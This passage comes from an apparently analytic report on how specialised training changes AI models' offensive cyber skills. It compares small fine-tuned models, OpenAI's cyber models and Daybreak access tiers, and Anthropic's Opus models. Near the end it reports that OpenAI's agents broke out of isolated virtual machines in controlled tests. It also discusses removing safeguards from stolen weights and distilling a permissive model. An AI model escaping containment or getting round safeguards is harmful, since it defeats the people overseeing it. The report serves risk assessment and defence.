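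Training did not make up for everything the small base model lacked. Normann and colleagues deliberately excluded escapes from Docker containers (closed-off environments for running software) from the training tasks. When tested on such an escape, their trained model succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs. It usually recognised the weakness but could not finish the attack. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, succeeded in all ten. The researchers think the small model had probably learned too little about Docker in pretraining.

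### New tasks and other skills

The Docker result comes from only one scenario, but other experiments also found that gains carried over unevenly to unfamiliar tasks. Muzsai and colleagues tried their codebreaking models on picoCTF, a broader set of 120 security challenges. Two versions trained with hints solved 18%, about 11 percentage points more than the base model. The version trained without hints, which had been the most consistent at codebreaking, improved by only one point. Most of the challenges came with files that the model could not handle well, which limited every version.

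They also report that one version's score on a multiple-choice cryptography test rose by 15 points to 19%, again counting a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right. If a question has eight options and one right answer, eight random guesses will include the right one about two-thirds of the time. A score of 19% therefore suggests the model was mostly failing to give usable answers, so the improvement may reflect little transfer of skill to cryptography.

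Longer training can also make transfer worse. Normann and colleagues found that success on new examples eventually fell while success on the training tasks stayed high. The fall was largest when training included a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. Models trained with that bonus often tried familiar exploits before looking for evidence that they would work.

*Feyospace-v1* examined transfer in the other direction, from programming to security, by comparing related models with different post-training. Training aimed at coding clearly improved capture-the-flag results in some cases and made them substantially worse in others. *Feyospace-v1* attributes the difference to whether the training examples taught the kind of security reasoning that the test requires. Better coding will therefore not always bring better hacking, though this doesn't refute Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, which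 is a much stronger model.

There is less evidence about whether security training weakens a model's other skills. Kong, Muzsai, Zhuo and their respective colleagues tested their models only on security tasks. The best evidence comes from *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Cisco model built for security analysis rather than hacking. The team took the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it further on 8 billion tokens of security text. They then trained it on about two million worked examples, just over a quarter of them about security, and used reinforcement learning on security, mathematics and following instructions.

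Cisco compared its model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own finished version of the same pretrained model. Cisco's model was much better at sorting vulnerabilities into standard categories, scoring 75.3% against 53.1%. The gap was about the same on a newer set of vulnerabilities, at 70.4% against 47.3%, so the model had not just memorised old cases. But it did slightly worse than Meta's model on two broad tests of security knowledge.

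Outside security, it scored 43.3% on competition mathematics, compared with 47.9% for Meta's version. It was also slightly behind on general knowledge, programming and following precise instructions, though the last two differences were within the margin of error. It did better on questions that require combining facts from several documents (60.5% against 49.6%) and on a test of how often its answers win against a reference model's (62.6% against 25.4%). The paper calls the latter a 146% improvement, which is the relative increase; the difference is 37 percentage points.

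We cannot attribute these changes to the security training alone, because most of the worked examples covered other subjects, including mathematics and code. Those examples may have prevented larger losses. A developer who trained only on security tasks might see larger losses, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Small specialists against large generalists

The table compares the trained models with the best frontier result on the same test in the same paper. All figures are percentages. For Yang and colleagues, the "before" column shows the score of Meta's version. The table excludes the codebreaking experiment because its trained and frontier models may have faced different sets of challenges.

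| Experiment | Test | Before | After | Best frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, 32B model | Three capture-the-flag benchmarks | 22.0 | 31.9 | 39.0 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Kong and colleagues | AutoPenBench, three tries | 3.0 | 24.2 | 27.3 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Kong and colleagues | Cybench, three tries | 7.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Normann and colleagues | Privilege escalation, 20 rounds | 40.8 | 93.3 | 100 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
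| Yang and colleagues | Classifying vulnerabilities | 53.1 | 75.3 | 73.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| Yang and colleagues | Threat-intelligence questions | 60.7 | 69.1 | 81.9 (GPT-5) |

On narrow tasks, specialised training made up for much of the small models' disadvantage in size. Cisco's model slightly outscored the frontier models at classifying vulnerabilities but was well behind GPT-5 on questions that needed broader knowledge. When Normann and colleagues allowed only five rounds, their small model scored 78.3%, against 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that training it cost about $121, and that each success cost about one eighty-third as much as with Claude. The low cost helps defenders who want to keep sensitive data on a local machine, but it also helps attackers. OpenAI has examined that danger by fine-tuning its own open-weight model to test the worst case.

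The comparisons with frontier models are less reliable than those with the base model, because a model's score depends on the software that connects it to its tools and on how long it is allowed to work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 15.0% on Cybench when Kong and colleagues gave it three tries of up to 15 turns each, but 30.0% on first attempts when Zhuo and colleagues allowed 40 turns and used different software. The tie between Pentest-R1 and Claude may therefore be largely due to the test conditions. Zhuo and colleagues also left out OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were both already available, so their results may understate the gap to the frontier.

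The tests are also much easier than the best current tests. None of these small models has been shown to finish anything like the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack.

A stronger base model may well gain more from the same specialised training. The same 486 records raised the average score of the largest Qwen3 model by 9.9 percentage points, but those of the two smaller models by only 5.6. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but such an effect would benefit a developer that wants to give its frontier model further security training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

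## Cyber models built on purpose by frontier developers

OpenAI has repeatedly given its general-purpose models further training for security work. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, counts four such models in 2026, released in April, June, August and November. They are far stronger than the small open-weight models in the experiments above, and OpenAI sometimes publishes scores for both a cyber version and the general model it came from. But OpenAI runs most of these tests itself, and, according to Shao, it uses the same training both to improve specialised skills and to make the models refuse less often.

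### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5-Cyber

The series grew out of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described it as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, so the company was seeking some cyber skill before it offered a separate cyber model. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for the High level.

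If OpenAI kept security exercises in the general models that followed, the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber measures only the effect of the extra training. The effect of all the security training could be larger.

GPT-5.4-Cyber came out in April. TechRadar's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* reports that it refused less and added reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. This addition may partly have been a new permission rather than a new skill, since in May OpenAI listed reverse engineering among the tasks that approved users could do with ordinary GPT-5.5 once it loosened their classifier safeguards.

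The GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, also from May, is the clearest case of a model that refuses less without being much more skilled. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* says that the company trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of a published flaw in a web framework. GPT-5.5 refused by default but complied for a user in Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers. The second was to run the demonstration against a named live website. GPT-5.5 refused even the vetted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tested it successfully on a local server. Nothing in the example suggests that GPT-5.5 lacked the skill, since it had already written the exploit.

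The full version followed on 22 June, and this time OpenAI also wanted the model to be more skilled. The percentage scores below come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known vulnerability | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find vulnerabilities in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1 | 69.8 |
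| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit | 25.95 | 39.5 |

The gain on ExploitGym was by far the largest, at nearly 14 percentage points. This is what we would expect if targeted training helps most with exploitation, the skill that programmers practise least in ordinary work. But GPT-5.5 also had the most room to improve on that test. The cyber version eliminated 21% of GPT-5.5's failures on CyberGym and 18% on each of the other two tests. By that measure, the training helped about equally on all three.

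Some of the gain could also come from fewer refusals. OpenAI's post does not separate tasks GPT-5.5 refused from tasks it tried and failed.

### What GPT-5.6-Cyber gained

GPT-5.6-Cyber, released on 10 August, is the cyber model with the most detailed published comparison to its parent, GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed 95.0% of sensitive requests, which include developing exploit chains, getting around logins and raising an ordinary account's privileges. Sol completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, and the previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

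A success rate on any set of tasks is the product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

The completion rate depends on a model's willingness to attempt tasks and its skill at them, but it mainly reflects willingness. A model scores 2% if it attempts every task and almost always fails, or if it attempts one task in fifty and always succeeds.

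The score of GPT-5.5-Cyber confirms that completion rates don't measure skill. Its rate was nearly thirty times that of Sol with Blue access, which refused almost everything on this test, yet OpenAI found that Sol was better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities. The rise from 57.3% to 95.0% between the two cyber models also addressed security researchers' complaint to OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused too much of their work.

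Four other tests say more about skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on two and lost on two.

GPT-5.6-Cyber won on ExploitGym, where it also beat GPT-5.5-Cyber. The published scores, 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber in later reports, are not comparable because OpenAI switched to a new implementation of the test in August.

It also did best on a test of finding zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. Each model received the current release of an open-source project and had to demonstrate the most damaging vulnerability it could find. Its score depended on how severe the findings were, how accurately it judged their severity and how well it wrote them up. OpenAI credits the result to specialised training.

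Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. The project in this test contains at least one known flaw, but the model can report others. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. If so, it may have been no worse at finding flaws, though a vague report is less useful to whoever has to write the fix.

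Sol also beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, the harder of the two exploit tests. In the standard setting of 300 turns, Sol led and used fewer tokens to solve tasks. With 600 turns, its lead narrowed, but GPT-5.6-Cyber did not overtake it. GPT-5.6-Cyber may therefore have run out of turns in the standard setting on some tasks it could have finished.

GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than Sol, so it uses more tokens. On a test with a generous token limit, this could raise its score even without better knowledge of exploitation. Running both models on ExploitGym with the same token budget would show how much of its lead over Sol came from longer reasoning.

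OpenAI claims only that GPT-5.6-Cyber improved on some of the specialised tasks it was directly trained for. The small-model experiments similarly showed large gains close to the training tasks and uneven gains elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that the new model outperformed all of OpenAI's other models at every task, which contradicts OpenAI's account of the two tests that Sol won.

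The cyber version was useful in practice. OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and over 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating system kernel. SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model took less than a day to solve problems that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. But neither company reported a comparison in which Sol attempted the same work without refusing, so these results don't show how much the specialised training contributed.

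### GPT-6 Cyber against GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained it to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities and to stay within the limits a researcher sets, which it did more reliably than GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI says the model outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, including those Astra did not refuse. If that is right, GPT-6 Cyber is more skilled than Astra as well as less likely to refuse.

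However, the tasks Astra attempted may not be typical. When a model refuses the most openly offensive requests, mainly milder ones remain to compare, and exploit training might improve performance more on the refused tasks.

On a test of web penetration testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws present, a measure called recall, and Astra found 32%. This is a useful gain of about a quarter, but GPT-6 Cyber still missed most of the flaws. Recall does not account for false alarms, so a model can raise it by reporting more doubtful findings.

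RemoteExploitBench cannot add to this comparison because Astra refused every task. The test also seems to be small. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so its 95% score implies about twenty tasks if each counts equally.

OpenAI's most striking result is on the Linux kernel, where GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, of which 588 were previously unknown. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 exploits with the same testing system. The almost sixfold increase combines the effect of a newer generation of general model with the effect of specialised training. Astra's result on the same task would separate the two effects.

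Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides an outside measure of how much the general models improved. In one set of 226 challenges, a model has to attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody plants a flaw, so the model may have to discover a new one. Sol solved 34 of these challenges and Astra solved 86. On a separate set of long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. The improvement was uneven. Both models evaded detection only about half the time, and neither solved any challenge in the hardest group.

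Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports an even larger jump on "Zero Energy", the hardest cyber range of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Astra took over the simulated company network in all 11 runs that finished, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. Sol never succeeded. Because of a set-up error, both Astra models started further inside the network than the institute intended, though without login details.

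These results suggest that cyber skill improved more from Sol to Astra than from Astra to its cyber version, GPT-6 Cyber. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol, whereas GPT-6 Cyber found only a quarter more web flaws than Astra. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and OpenAI may have included security exercises in Astra's own training. Still, targeted training looks like a supplement to a strong general model, with its clearest benefit in exploit development.

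Range tests will not show whether a specialised model is better than a general one once the general model reaches the top score. GPT-6.2 Astra already has the top score on Zero Energy, so a specialised version could only match it, even if that version were much better at exploiting real software. Researchers would learn more from tasks that Astra still fails, provided they tested a copy that did not refuse.

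### The two Daybreak tiers

OpenAI controls access to all this through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Its two tiers correspond to the two kinds of barrier a customer can meet, outer screening and trained refusals. Daybreak Blue removes the screening from general models such as Sol but leaves the refusals in place. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for jobs such as reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to a break-in and checking patches.

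Daybreak Red adds the purpose-trained models, which are trained to refuse fewer requests. It is for teams whose authorised work includes developing exploits or simulating attacks. A small group of approved Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber first, with the rest to follow.

For both tiers, OpenAI verifies the customer's identity, monitors use and requires legal statements about the purpose of the work. Since September, it has also required individual users to sign in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

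The design depends on whether refusals come from a classifier or from the model's training. OpenAI can switch off a classifier for one approved customer, but a trained refusal is part of the model's parameters and affects everyone who uses it. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it invested more in trained refusals. This better protects the public if an attacker gets past the classifiers, but it also makes the model refuse more of Blue customers' work. OpenAI then needs a second model for the customers it trusts most, even if it doesn't want that model to be more skilled.

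### What Google and Anthropic have done

Google has tried both specialised training and wider access. In September 2026 it released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber as a companion to Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of its smaller, cheaper models. Shao writes that Google had emphasised a lightweight, low-cost model for repeatedly scanning large codebases, which fits Flash Cyber. Low cost matters because programmers change large projects many times a day, and any change can introduce a flaw. A company can afford to scan every change with a cheap model and use an expensive one only for findings that need a closer look.

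Google has since begun offering vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails, through its Fairwind programme. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted users capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block. Both programmes give defenders a strong general model that refuses less but isn't necessarily more skilled at cyber tasks.

In 2025, Anthropic sought some cyber skills but tried to limit them to those defenders need most. *Building AI for cyber defenders* describes the company's work to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it had deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

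The distinction between defence and offence makes sense as a rule for choosing training tasks, because a developer can reward a model for writing a working patch and never for taking over a machine. But the skills overlap, since a defender sometimes needs an exploit to show that a flaw is serious or that a patch has closed it.

General progress also weakened the limit within months, since Mythos Preview became good at exploitation without, on Anthropic's account, any explicit training for it.

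### Should defenders get these models first?

OpenAI expects attackers to use AI at much greater speed and scale, including in attacks that run without human direction, and argues for cyber models as a way to give defenders the strongest tools before that happens. General training already produces much of the skill, so a developer that refused to build a cyber model would not prevent the skill from spreading.

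AISI also argues that while closed models are ahead of open-weight ones, defenders who can use them have time to prepare for the day when anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards. How much time they have is uncertain. Less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had nearly matched it on AISI's 32-step network attack. However, GPT-5.5 was also a closed model with safeguards.

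Refusals by general models also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across frontier models. The problem became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alex Goller of Illumio, a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident, and that Daybreak Blue solved this problem. His example supports fewer restrictions for responders, but it does not show that they need a model with extra training in exploitation.

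The Firefox results are better evidence for that. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, even though Mozilla had already used several generations of frontier models to harden the browser. It also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than people had thought. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the new flaws, and attackers can't exploit a flaw once it is fixed, whatever model they have.

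A head start helps much less if maintainers don't fix the flaws in time. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws, maintainers fix 50 a week, and attackers get an equally capable model after 12 weeks. By then, 400 flaws will still be open. Finding another 1,000 would not help unless the maintainers could also work faster.

OpenAI agrees that patching is now the bottleneck. It cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project pays security researchers to check reports and fixes before they reach the volunteers who maintain the software. In its first five days, the project produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches, so even a well-staffed effort found problems faster than it fixed them. OpenAI also says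 that its code-scanning product has led to over 500,000 repairs, but it counted most of these automatically. Human reviewers marked just over 70,000 as fixed.

The unfinished repairs are also a reason to worry about leaks. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, it had 948 working Linux exploits. It had reported 304 critical findings to maintainers by then, and other fixes were still in progress. Anyone who stole the exploits could attack some unpatched machines without needing the model.

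Critics worry even more about attackers gaining access to the model itself. An approved customer could misuse it, or a criminal could take over that customer's account. OpenAI's checks and hardware keys make this harder, and the company monitors what customers do. It also lets security companies build GPT-5.5 into their products without giving their own customers direct access to the model, which reduces the number of people who could misuse it. None of these measures would help if someone stole the model's parameters. The thief could then remove the safeguards and run the model where OpenAI could not see it. AISI warns that people can already do this with open-weight models.

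As part of its response, OpenAI used agents powered by GPT-6 Cyber and other models to find weaknesses in its own systems by attacking them, including the infrastructure on which it trains its models. In controlled tests, the agents combined several flaws to break out of isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. The exercise probably made theft harder, but it also showed that these agents could defeat a common method of containing them.

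A rival may be able to copy a cyber model's skill without stealing the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, warns of adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a stronger one without permission. Two of the small-model experiments suggest this could work for cyber skill, because training on 2,000 or fewer records of successful attempts improved a small model considerably. Those gains were on fairly easy tasks, so a copy would probably fall well short of GPT-6 Cyber. But a cyber model that answers almost every request can supply training examples that Astra would refuse to give.

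Supporters can reply that a leaked Astra would be nearly as dangerous as a leaked GPT-6 Cyber. Astra's refusals are only a small obstacle to someone who has the parameters and can retrain them, and its underlying skill is already high. Building GPT-6 Cyber would then add only the risk that comes from its specialised training.

If Astra is nearly as skilled, the benefit of GPT-6 Cyber is also smaller, because OpenAI could give defenders a version of Astra that merely refuses less, much as Google does with Argon. OpenAI's best answer is that its cyber training improved skill on tasks that Astra did not refuse, and that GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in Firefox that earlier models had missed. OpenAI could test this by running a permissive copy of Astra on the version of Firefox that GPT-6 Cyber searched, with the same budget, and counting how many of the 81 flaws it finds.

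## What happens when cyber training is left out

While OpenAI was giving some of its models extra training for security work, Anthropic was trying to limit cyber skill in its general-purpose Opus models. In April 2026 it experimented with limiting the skill in one model, and in May and July it released two more that it had avoided training on cyber tasks. All three models improved at programming and other work, so they show how far cyber skill rises when the developer isn't trying to increase it.

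### The attempt to hold back Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It chose Opus 4.7, the weaker model, to test new cyber safeguards before releasing anything as strong as Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that it had also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Reducing a skill differentially means lowering it relative to the model's other skills, so the effort could succeed even if the cyber score stayed level, as long as the other scores rose.

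Anthropic did not explain its method or claim that the effort worked. In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, Bathgate referred to "new techniques", which is more than the launch post claimed.

The best available comparison comes from CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks. Opus 4.6 reproduced 73.8% of the vulnerabilities and Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1%. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three.

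The figure for Opus 4.6 has been revised. Anthropic first reported 66.6%, the score that appeared beside Mythos Preview's 0.83, and raised it by 7.2 points after changing the test software to draw out more of the model's cyber skill. That increase is ten times the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared Opus 4.7 with the old figure would conclude that cyber skill had risen by 6.5 points.

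Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at ordinary programming, scoring 70% against 58% on CursorBench, a coding test run by the company behind the Cursor editor. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi describes its cyber skill as similar to that of Opus 4.6. Its cyber skill therefore seems to have fallen relative to its programming skill, as Anthropic intended.

But we don't know what Opus 4.7 would have scored if Anthropic had not tried to reduce its cyber capabilities, because Anthropic has not published results for a copy trained without that effort. The next model, Opus 4.8, gained 5.7 points on CyberGym, which might suggest that Opus 4.7 missed a gain it would otherwise have made, although progress on a single benchmark is uneven.

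General improvements also helped with security work in ways that CyberGym does not measure. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, reported that Opus 4.7 scored 98.5% on its visual acuity test, up from 54.5% for Opus 4.6. XBOW said it could now use Opus for a whole class of work that it couldn't before. Penetration testers and intruders both have to operate websites and read what is on the screen. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have withheld this visual skill without making the model worse for everyone who uses it to operate computers.

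### Avoiding cyber tasks in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The training and cyber chapters of the Opus 4.8 system card, published in May, did not mention this. The Opus 5 system card makes the weaker claim that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks.

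The difference in wording could matter, because a company that intentionally avoids cyber tasks presumably looks for them and removes them, while one that doesn't deliberately train on them might keep bug-fixing exercises that happen to include security holes. Neither statement covers pretraining, so Opus 5 may have been pretrained on as much text about hacking as any other model.

Anthropic made a similar statement about Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Opus 4.8, and attributes whatever cyber skill Sonnet 5 has to its general abilities.

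To see what the omission did, we can compare Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released between them. Anthropic tested all three with its production safeguards turned off. The comparison uses four tests:

- OSS-Fuzz is the discovery test described earlier. A model has some success if it causes a crash, and a complete exploit if it seizes control of the program.
- Firefox 147 starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine, sorted into 50 categories. The model has to work out which crashes are useful, then develop one into an exploit that copies a secret file. It gets five attempts per category, and half marks for partial control of the processor.
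- CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, tests whole operations. The model has to choose and order its steps, keep within set constraints and recover from mistakes, in networks with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but keeps them private, so a model cannot have read the solutions. Anthropic used nine of them.
- ExploitBench is the 16-step exploit test on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model made five attempts at each of its 41 flaws in each of two settings, or 410 in all. In one of the settings, the test software told the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

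### How much of the gap Opus 5 closed

Opus 5 scored between the other two models on every measure. A simple way to describe its position is the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that it closed:

$$s=\frac{x_{\text{Opus 5}}-x_{\text{Opus 4.8}}}{x_{\text{Mythos 5}}-x_{\text{Opus 4.8}}}$$

where x is a model's score. On Firefox, for example, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of attempts, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Opus 5 was 43.6 points ahead of Opus 4.8, out of a gap of 79.6 points, so it closed 55% of the gap.

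| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
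| ExploitBench, full code execution | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

(The average steps on ExploitBench are from the setting that told models to keep trying.)

On all three tests that separate the early stages of an attack from the final exploit, Opus 5 closed more of the gap on the early stages. On the Firefox test, for example, Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 of 250 attempts and turned 131 of those (60%) into a full exploit. The rate of turning partial control into a full exploit was 98% for Mythos 5 (221 of 225) and 13% for Opus 4.8.

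This fits the earlier account of how skill at finding vulnerabilities develops from debugging. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is much better than earlier models at checking its work and persisting until it succeeds. In one example, it traced a bug in a package manager (a program that installs other software) to its root cause and fixed an edge case that the community's patch had missed. A similar oversight in a security patch would be useful to an attacker.

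The percentages are imprecise. CyScenarioBench has only nine challenges here, so a model that went from never solving one challenge to always solving it would gain 11 points, half the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. On OSS-Fuzz, two equally skilled models would produce counts as far apart as 4 and 13 about 5% of the time. If success on Firefox still depends mostly on two flaws, as it did for Mythos Preview, the 55% may reflect how well each model handles those two.

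The 99% figure may also make Opus 5 look better than it is. Mythos Preview had some success on about 77% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, so three strong models all scored between 77% and 80%. The remaining targets could be very hard, in which case the test can no longer distinguish a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities from one that is excellent at it.

The shares also depend on the scale used. Epoch AI's capability index assumes that equal steps in ability produce equal steps in the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, Opus 5 closes about 91% of the gap in full code execution on ExploitBench, rather than 75%, because Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded and going from almost never to sometimes is a large step on this scale. The shares for Firefox exploits, CyScenarioBench and any success on OSS-Fuzz change by less than four points.

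ExploitGym, the other exploit test in the card, supports the more favourable reading. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 and approached Mythos 5 when each model had two hours per task. However, each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so a model that judged leniently would have inflated its own score.

### Does the missing training explain the rest?

If we accept Anthropic's account, Opus 5 became much better at hacking without deliberate cyber training. It remained behind Mythos 5, but it's much less clear that the missing training is the reason.

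The general results suggest that Opus 5 is not simply a weaker model than Mythos 5. On Anthropic's own capability index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), a statistical tie.

The card's AI research tasks provide a second, rougher control. They have little to do with security, and Anthropic gives scores for both models.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
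|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 372× | 449× | 431× |
| Speeding up language model training | 51× | 69× | 70× |
| The same, from code that is already fast | not given | 14.2× | 8.4× |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 24.7 | 31.3 | 29.6 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 70.4% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 4.78 | 5.68 | 4.51 |

Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on three tasks and worse on three. The card doesn't include Opus 4.8 scores for these tasks, so the gap calculation has to start from Opus 4.7. On the five tasks with all three scores, Opus 5 closed a median of 94% of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The shares range from well over 100% on two tasks to a negative figure for forecasting, where Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.7. These results don't suggest a general weakness large enough to explain why Opus 5 produced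 so many fewer exploits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 seem to have about the same general ability g in Spearman's model, so the difference in exploitation belongs in the remainder ε.

Refusals could be part of that remainder. Turning off the classifiers does not remove trained refusals, and Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested.

Most of Opus 5's shortfall in exploitation is probably a real difference in skill rather than unwillingness. Opus 5 made no progress in only 13% of the Firefox attempts, compared with 10% for Mythos 5, so outright refusals cannot account for the 36-point difference in full exploits. Stopping early doesn't seem to explain much of the shortfall either, because telling Opus 5 to continue whenever it stopped early on ExploitBench raised its average only from 9.62 steps to 10.14.

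A harder problem is that we don't know whether Mythos 5 received any cyber training. Anthropic's launch post for Opus 5 and the cyber chapter of its system card repeatedly compare the two models but don't state whether Mythos 5 had such training. The summary and training section of the Mythos 5 card describe the data in the same general terms as for the Opus models and mention no cyber tasks. Anthropic's emphasis on what it left out of Opus 5 might suggest that it had put something into Mythos 5, but it may have emphasised the omission simply because Opus 5 was going to the general public.

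If Mythos 5 had no cyber training either, then the remaining gap between the two models has nothing to do with withholding it.

Mythos Preview gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for cyber skills, yet it was also ahead of Opus 5 at exploitation. It produced 12 complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, and its rate of full exploits on Firefox was 70.8% when Anthropic reran the test. It was no better than Opus 5 at the early stages of those two tests. So a similar pattern appears between two models that Anthropic says had no explicit cyber training. Perhaps Mythos Preview's training still included security exercises that Anthropic later took care to avoid. If not, something else about the Mythos models must explain the pattern.

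Size is an obvious possible explanation. Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5, costs twice as much to use as Opus 5. Larger models usually cost more to run, so this suggests that Fable 5 is larger than Opus 5, though price is not a reliable measure of size. A larger network can retain more of the rare material in its pretraining data, including exploit techniques. In Normann and colleagues' Docker test, a larger untrained model passed and their small trained one mostly failed, which also suggests that size matters.

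Biology fits this explanation too. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, but Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 stronger at long, autonomous biological research. The launch post does not mention leaving any biology training out of Opus 5. A model could therefore fall behind Mythos 5 in a demanding specialist field even if its developer did not withhold training in it. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi gives weight to both causes, attributing the weakness in cyber offence and biological threats partly to avoided training, but also saying that Mythos 5 feels like a bigger model.

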